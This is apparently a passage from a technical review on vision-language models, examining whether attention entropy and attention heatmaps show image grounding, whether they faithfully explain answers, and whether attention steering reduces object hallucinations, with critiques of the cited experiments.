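A model can use an image and still give the same answer without it. Suppose a model always answers "Is there a dog?" correctly from the photo but guesses "Yes" when there is no photo. If half the photos contain a dog, its answer stays the same for half the questions. Labeling answers by whether they change when the image is removed would mark that half as prior-driven, even though the model's original answers were grounded in the photos.

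Replacing the photo with one that has a different correct answer avoids this mistake. If the model switches to "No" when the new photo has no dog, its original "Yes" depended on the image. A change in probability can also show that the image affected the model, even when the answer stays the same. For example, the probability of "Yes" might be 0.60 without the photo and 0.99 with it.

A changed answer can mislead too. If researchers sample answers with some randomness, a model may give different answers to the same question about the same photo. They need to measure how often this happens before attributing a change to the image. A model may also respond to something irrelevant in the new photo, such as its brightness, so it's best to change only the relevant content, for example by editing out the dog.

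### The test that attention entropy needs

If concentrated attention is a sign of grounding, it should predict whether an answer depends on the image. To test this, researchers could measure attention entropy while the model answers with the original photo, then replace the photo with several others, including at least one that calls for a different answer. They could use AUROC to measure how well low entropy predicts which answers change to match the new photo.

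Researchers would need to calculate the AUROC for predicting grounding separately for right and wrong answers. In the example at the start of this section, 90% of grounded answers and 70% of prior-driven ones were right. A score that perfectly identified right answers, but contained no other information about grounding, would have an AUROC of 0.60. Among the right answers, its AUROC would be 0.5.

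The comparison should also include attention mass and output confidence, and the questions should be of the same type. Otherwise, entropy might only distinguish document questions, which usually need the image, from medical questions, which often don't. In captions, word position should also be held constant.

None of the studies discussed here tests attention entropy by removing the image. Chen and colleagues used a blank image to identify prior-driven hallucinations, but the attention scores they tested measure only the amount of attention. Miah and colleagues found attention ratios unreliable on their own for detecting unsuitable images. That task differs from detecting whether a model used the image, because a model can ignore a suitable one.

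## Whether attention explains the answer

Even if attention entropy predicted grounded answers perfectly, that wouldn't show that the patches a model attended to caused its answer. Researchers first debated this kind of claim about text models. By 2019, heatmaps of attention over words were a common way to explain a model's output, and many papers treated the most attended words as the reasons for a prediction.

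### The debate over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, changing the attention should change the prediction. They tested this on models that classify texts, answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In these models, one attention step combines the vectors of all the words, and the prediction depends on the result.

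In one example, a model scored a negative film review at 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, with its attention concentrated on the word "waste". Keeping the rest of the model fixed, the researchers constructed a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. The researchers concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading, because "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason for the prediction.

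Attention patterns with different entropies can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have values of 2, 0 and 1 (single numbers instead of vectors). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The two patterns put weight on different tokens, and their entropies are 0.69 and 0 nats, but the rest of the model receives the same input.

Jain and Wallace also compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to the word, and how much the output changes when the word is missing. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for sensitivity and from 0.05 to 0.44 for missing words.

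The models in these comparisons process the text in both directions before the attention step, so the vector for "was" can already contain information about "waste". When the researchers used a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A likely reason for the difference is that the original models mix information between positions, which vision-language models also do.

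Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace's test gave the alternative weights too much freedom because it chose new weights for each text separately, while a real model produces its weights for every text from the same parameters. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, the attention could differ less from the original than it had in Jain and Wallace's test. They also gave the original model's weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The simpler model did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, which suggests that the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

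Their other objection was that an output can have more than one explanation. If a review calls a film both "boring" and "a waste", a model could reach the same score from either description. A second attention pattern that gives the same result doesn't prove that the first one was wrong.

Both sides of the debate apply to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each head has 576 weights on the image, but its output has only 128 numbers. Keeping the output and the total attention on the image fixed imposes 129 conditions, which leaves at least 447 independent ways to change the weights slightly without affecting the answer. But the weights can't vary freely. Once the keys are fixed, they depend on a query of only 128 numbers, and almost any small change to the query would also change the output. So although many other heatmaps are compatible with the same answer, the model could hardly have produced most of them.

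The debate also made clear that people want two different things from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what actually produced the output. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a dog is wearing a collar, and its heatmap highlights the collar. The explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the answer depended on those patches. One sign of this would be the answer changing to "No" when someone edits the collar out. People tend to judge heatmaps by how plausible they look, which is weak evidence that they are faithful.

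### What a weight leaves out

A token's effect depends on its value vector *v* as well as its attention weight *a*. A matrix *W* converts the head's output into the format of the model's main vectors. If we ignore later layers and the final rescaling, token *i* changes the lead of "Yes" over "No" by

$$c_i = a_i\,(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot W v_i$$

where *u* is the vector that the model uses to score each word. Suppose the question is whether the dog is wearing a collar, and one head attends to three patches:

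| Patch | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 0.10 | +8 | +0.8 |
| Sofa | 0.50 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Curtain | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The collar has the smallest weight but the largest effect. The curtain has no effect, like the attention sinks that Kang and colleagues blocked with almost no loss of performance. The sofa has the largest weight, but it makes "Yes" less likely. A heatmap can't show this negative effect, because attention weights are never negative.

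*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tests whether an explanation gets the sign of a token's effect right, that is, whether the token supports or opposes the answer. If an explanation lists a token as the main support for an answer, removing that token should make the answer less likely. If the answer becomes more likely instead, the explanation has the sign wrong. Most of the explanation methods in the study had this problem, especially raw attention weights.

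Attention can also work against the right answer in a vision-language model. In some late layers of LLaVA-1.5, Mann and colleagues attributed most of the change in the correct word's lead to attention. The lead fell in those layers, with changes from −0.85 to −2.27, although attention to text may have been responsible.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information can pass through later layers along this residual path without further attention to the image. If a head in layer 14 copies information about the dog to the answer position, that information can remain there even when the heads in layer 25 attend to the curtain. A later layer can also cancel what an earlier one added.

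### Right evidence, wrong answer

Liu's *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) is the main evidence that a vision-language model can attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. It uses questions from VisualCOT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the part of the image that contains the answer. The main experiments cover four sets of questions about infographics, scanned documents, receipts and text in photos.

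In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated it on small regions that often matched the boxes. Across the model families, deep layers gave the evidence more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one error, the model attended to the right part of a product's packaging but connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

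Liu measured how well each layer located the evidence by calculating an AUROC for ranking patches inside the box above those outside it. This AUROC does not measure whether answers are correct. On 100 questions about text in photos, it averaged 0.84 across all layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.92 across the best four. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.80. The best-layer averages are slightly optimistic because Liu chose the layers on the same 100 questions. But on the full set of tasks, attention maps from the chosen layers still scored 0.79 to 0.85 in six models.

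One weakness of the finding about wrong answers is that it compares averages. If the evidence gets four times as much attention as other patches in half of the wrong answers and the same amount in the other half, the average is still 2.5 times. The study doesn't report how often the model attended to the evidence and still answered wrongly. A model can also attend to the right line of a receipt when the digits aren't legible in the image tokens. "Seeing" here means attending to the right location, so the error may still come from poor perception.

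Liu then used the attention maps to improve the answers. The method averages the attention of the best 10% of layers and removes isolated patches with more than ten times the attention of every neighbour. Many of these patches are probably sinks. The method then blurs the map and darkens the parts of the image that received little attention, by up to half. The model answers again from this edited image, with an instruction to use words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region.

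| Model | Exact match, ordinary | Exact match, highlighted | Source of the attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4% | 54.1% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% | 78.4% | itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 75.8% | itself |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6% | 61.2% | itself |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3% | 75.3% | itself |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% | 83.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
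| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3% | 82.9% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. But four of them used attention from a different model, because extracting their own used too much memory. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had the largest gain at 11.1 points, was one of these four, so its result shows that it benefits from a stronger model's attention, not that it had already found the evidence. The other four models gained about 5 to 6 points from their own attention, which better supports the claim that they had located evidence and failed to use it.

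Part of the gain may come from the new instruction. All four sets of questions ask about text in the image, so telling the model to use only words from the image could raise the exact-match score by itself. Liu tested a different instruction, which told the models to focus on the most relevant evidence, and accuracy changed by less than one point in every model. Giving the models the original image with the new instruction would be a better control.

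The location of the highlighting does seem to matter, since a competing method that used final-layer attention located the evidence less accurately and improved accuracy less. The attention maps are therefore useful for finding evidence, but that doesn't make them a faithful explanation of the original answers. For example, a map that highlights the correct price on a receipt is a poor explanation of why the model gave the wrong price.

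### Covering the most attended patches

A direct way to test whether an answer depends on the attended patches is to cover them. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% most attended patches, which reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, even though they found almost no correlation between its shape and correctness. They report no masking result for Qwen2-VL. (Its puzzlingly low accuracy of 28.8% turns out to be for counting questions only, and it got 87.4% on POPE.)

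Neither *Where Reliability Lives* nor *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* compares this with masking the same number of random patches. The only random control is for a different experiment, which switched off individual units inside the model. If "30%" refers to the number of patches, the test masks 173 of LLaVA's 576 patches, and losing that much of a photo could reduce accuracy wherever the masked patches are.

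In Liu's tests, masking 30% of patches at random cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on questions about text in photos from 48% to under 12%. Reading is especially sensitive to missing patches, so we can't subtract this drop from the one that Mann and colleagues found. But because random masking can lower accuracy this much, a drop of 8 or 11 points isn't evidence that the attended patches mattered more than others.

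The masking test could also underestimate the importance of attention. Some of the most attended patches may be sinks, and masking those would do little. The image encoder also spreads information between patches, so neighbouring tokens may still contain traces of a masked dog. A better experiment would mask equal numbers of highly attended, random and rarely attended patches, with the sinks listed separately. It would also report how many individual answers changed, since any that go from wrong to right may hide part of the effect.

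Even if masking proved that the attended patches were necessary, that wouldn't make entropy a sign of correctness. Suppose a model always concentrates on the dog when asked about its collar, and covering the dog always ruins the answer. If attention is equally concentrated when the model gets the collar wrong, entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Correct answers can also come with scattered attention. Mann and colleagues found entropy above 4.5 in about 22% of the correct LLaVA answers they examined. In nats, that threshold is equivalent to an even split over 90 patches. Most of these questions were about the whole scene, so scattered attention may have been appropriate.

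### Steering attention with entropy

If scattered attention contributes to hallucinations, making it more concentrated should reduce them. Song and colleagues tried this by changing LLaVA's attention scores as it wrote. For each image token, they took the absolute value of its score in every head of a layer and averaged these values to get *C*. They then raised the token's original score *s* in each head:

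$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + \lambda\, S\, C_i$$

Here *S* is the head's segment-level entropy and *λ* sets the steering strength. Heads with more scattered attention therefore receive a stronger correction.

With *λ* at 0.5, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 47.9% to 24.2%. But recall, the share of objects in the photos that the captions mentioned, also fell, from 78.1% to 68.2%. Stronger steering nearly stopped the model from naming objects:

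| *λ* | Captions with a hallucination | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 47.9% | 78.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.3 | 40.4% | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| 0.4 | 40.2% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 68.2% | 87.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 37.8% | 97.8% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 8.9% | 98.0% |

At a steering strength of 0.7, fewer than 2% of captions contain a hallucination, but the captions mention fewer than one in ten of the objects in the photos. Song and colleagues recognise that steering can improve hallucination scores by making captions mention fewer objects, and they chose 0.5 as a compromise. If we pool the figures over all captions, ordinary captions name about 78 real and 25 false objects for every 100 objects in the photos, while captions steered at 0.5 name about 68 real and 10 false ones. Steering at 0.5 therefore removes about two real objects for every three false ones.

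Limiting captions to 64 tokens also reduces hallucinations. With this limit, 21.3% of ordinary captions contained a hallucination, a smaller share than among long steered captions, but their F1 score was also lower (74.5 versus 76.6). Adding steering to the shorter captions lowered the share with a hallucination to 16.4%. That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with half for long captions, so much of steering's benefit seems to come from the later parts of long captions.

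Shorter outputs explain only part of steering's benefit. On POPE, where every answer is "Yes" or "No", steering raised LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.8%. It also reduced hallucinations in captions from Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

It is unclear whether these gains come from more concentrated attention. The correction is never negative and applies only to image tokens, so it also increases the attention mass on the image. For example, if a head's attention mass on the image is 0.10 and every image token's score rises by 1, the mass rises to 0.23 but the entropy over the image tokens doesn't change.

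The correction may even spread attention out. Suppose every head gives one patch a score of 2 and another a score of −6. Because *C* uses absolute values, the lower-scoring patch has the larger *C*. With *λ* and *S* both at 0.5, the scores become 2.5 and −4.5, and the ratio of their attention weights falls from about 3,000 to 1,100. Song and colleagues show examples of improved captions, but they don't report how much entropy falls after steering.

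They also don't test a version with a constant in place of *S*, which would show whether entropy is needed. The closest comparison is a method by Jiang and colleagues that rescales attention to the image without using entropy. Hallucinations appeared in 25.3% of captions with this method and 24.2% with entropy-based steering, while recall was 69.2% and 68.2%, respectively. As in detection, entropy seems to add little beyond the amount of attention.

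Computing entropy over blocks of neighbouring patches instead of object classes raised the share of captions containing a hallucination to 37.4%, well above the share with the original version. This seems to favour segment-level entropy, but changing the kind of entropy can also change its average size, and with it the strength of the steering. Lowering *λ* from 0.5 to 0.4 had an even larger effect, so the two versions need to be compared at equal average strength. Randomly reassigning a fifth of the image tokens to other segments raised the share only to 27.3%, so the method doesn't depend much on exact object boundaries.

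### The robot trial

Song and colleagues also tested steering on a four-legged robot. LLaVA-1.5-7B received a camera image and an instruction and named the object to approach. A separate detector then located that object, and conventional software planned the path. If LLaVA named something that wasn't there, the robot had no valid target.

With steering, the success rate rose from 66.7% to 91.7% when the robot had to reach one object, and from 41.7% to 75.0% when it had to visit two. The average number of proposed targets per episode that the detector couldn't find fell from 0.92 to 0.25 in the first task and from 1.58 to 0.63 in the second. These results are encouraging because the test measures the consequences of hallucinations instead of counting words in captions.

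However, each task had only 12 episode templates across four indoor scenes. The robot ran each template ten times, but these repeated runs aren't independent. The success rates are exactly 8, 11, 5 and 9 out of 12, which suggests that the runs of a template mostly succeeded or failed together, or that the researchers counted templates instead of runs.

If we count templates, steering gained three successes in the first task and four in the second. Even if it caused no new failures, a sign test would give p-values of 0.25 and 0.125. The trial is promising but too small to establish how much steering helps, and it has no comparison with steering that ignores entropy.

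### Other interventions

Li and colleagues developed AFIP from their work on visual blur. The method is intended to make image scores more consistent across heads. It raises the image scores in every head by the average magnitude of the strongest heads' scores, minus a penalty where those scores differ. It also adds image scores from earlier words to counter the decline in attention to the image as the text grows. It makes no changes when attention to text is far stronger than attention to the image, so that the model can still finish words and sentences.

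In LLaVA-1.5-7B, AFIP reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 55.4% to 16.8%. The share was 49.6% without the correction across heads and 19.3% without the earlier image scores. The correction across heads therefore accounts for most of the reduction. But it changes both the agreement between heads and the amount of attention to the image, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

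Li and colleagues report that precision rose from 74.0% to 91.3%, but they don't report recall, which is a serious omission given what happened to recall in Song and colleagues' experiment. The language in Li and colleagues' sample captions is also damaged. One steered caption describes a train moving "steadily through a rural." and another describes a man's clothing as "a light blue.", both with a noun missing. A third repeats that a living room has a television and a coffee table.

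Zohrabi and colleagues found that changing a model's internals often makes its text less fluent or less useful. They instead used HaloProbe to guide the choice of words from outside, which leaves the model's attention unchanged. This reduced hallucinations more than the interventions they compared it with.

*VEGAS* (2025) inserts more concentrated attention maps from the image encoder into the language model's middle layers when the model's own attention isn't focused on the main objects. In a LLaVA-type model, the encoder processes the image without receiving the question, so its map can't depend on whether the current word is "dog" or "sofa". Steering towards such a map may reduce hallucinations by favouring large, obvious objects, which models describe more reliably. That could help on average even if the map is wrong for a question about a small object in the background.

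LaSCD, from Cao and colleagues, doesn't change attention at all. It uses Laplacian energy to find the layer with the roughest attention map, then subtracts some of that layer's word scores from the final ones:

$$\tilde{z} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{rough}}$$

Suppose "Yes" leads "No" by 2 in the final scores and by 7 at the rough layer. With *α* at 0.5, the new lead is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 7, or −0.5, so the answer changes to "No". If the lead at the rough layer is 3 instead, the new lead is 1.5 and the answer stays the same. Cao and colleagues report fewer hallucinations with this method. Their main experiments don't use the layer with the lowest energy, so the results don't test their claim that this layer briefly recovers the right answer.

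### What successful steering proves

Changing an answer by steering attention confirms that attention scores have a causal effect on the output, which few people doubted. It doesn't show that the original attention pattern was a faithful explanation, because steering creates a pattern that the model didn't produce by itself. It also doesn't show that entropy can identify wrong answers.

If increasing attention to the image corrected one wrong answer in five, regardless of how concentrated attention was, a method that increased it more when entropy was high would still reduce errors. But entropy would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting which answers were wrong. Researchers could test this by shuffling the entropy values between heads and words, so that the average adjustment stays the same but no longer matches the attention pattern. If shuffled values worked equally well, the method's success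 would not be evidence that entropy can predict errors.

High attention entropy could still predict errors even if steering attention doesn't reduce them. If attention is scattered because the object isn't in the photo, high entropy could be an excellent warning, and forcing attention onto one patch might remove that warning without correcting the answer. A model trained or steered to concentrate its attention could therefore become harder to monitor, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

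To test whether concentration itself affects answers, researchers would have to change it without changing the attention mass. One way is to raise each patch's share *p* to a power *β* and then restore the original mass *M*:

$$a_i' = M\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

A *β* above 1 concentrates attention, and a *β* below 1 spreads it out. For the four-patch example used earlier, with shares of 0.75, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05, a *β* of 2 lowers the entropy from 0.82 to 0.20 nats and leaves the mass at 0.40. If scattered attention causes errors, then in captions of equal length and recall, sharpening should reduce errors and flattening should increase them. The experiment should treat sinks separately, because if a sink has the largest share, sharpening the map would mostly strengthen the sink.
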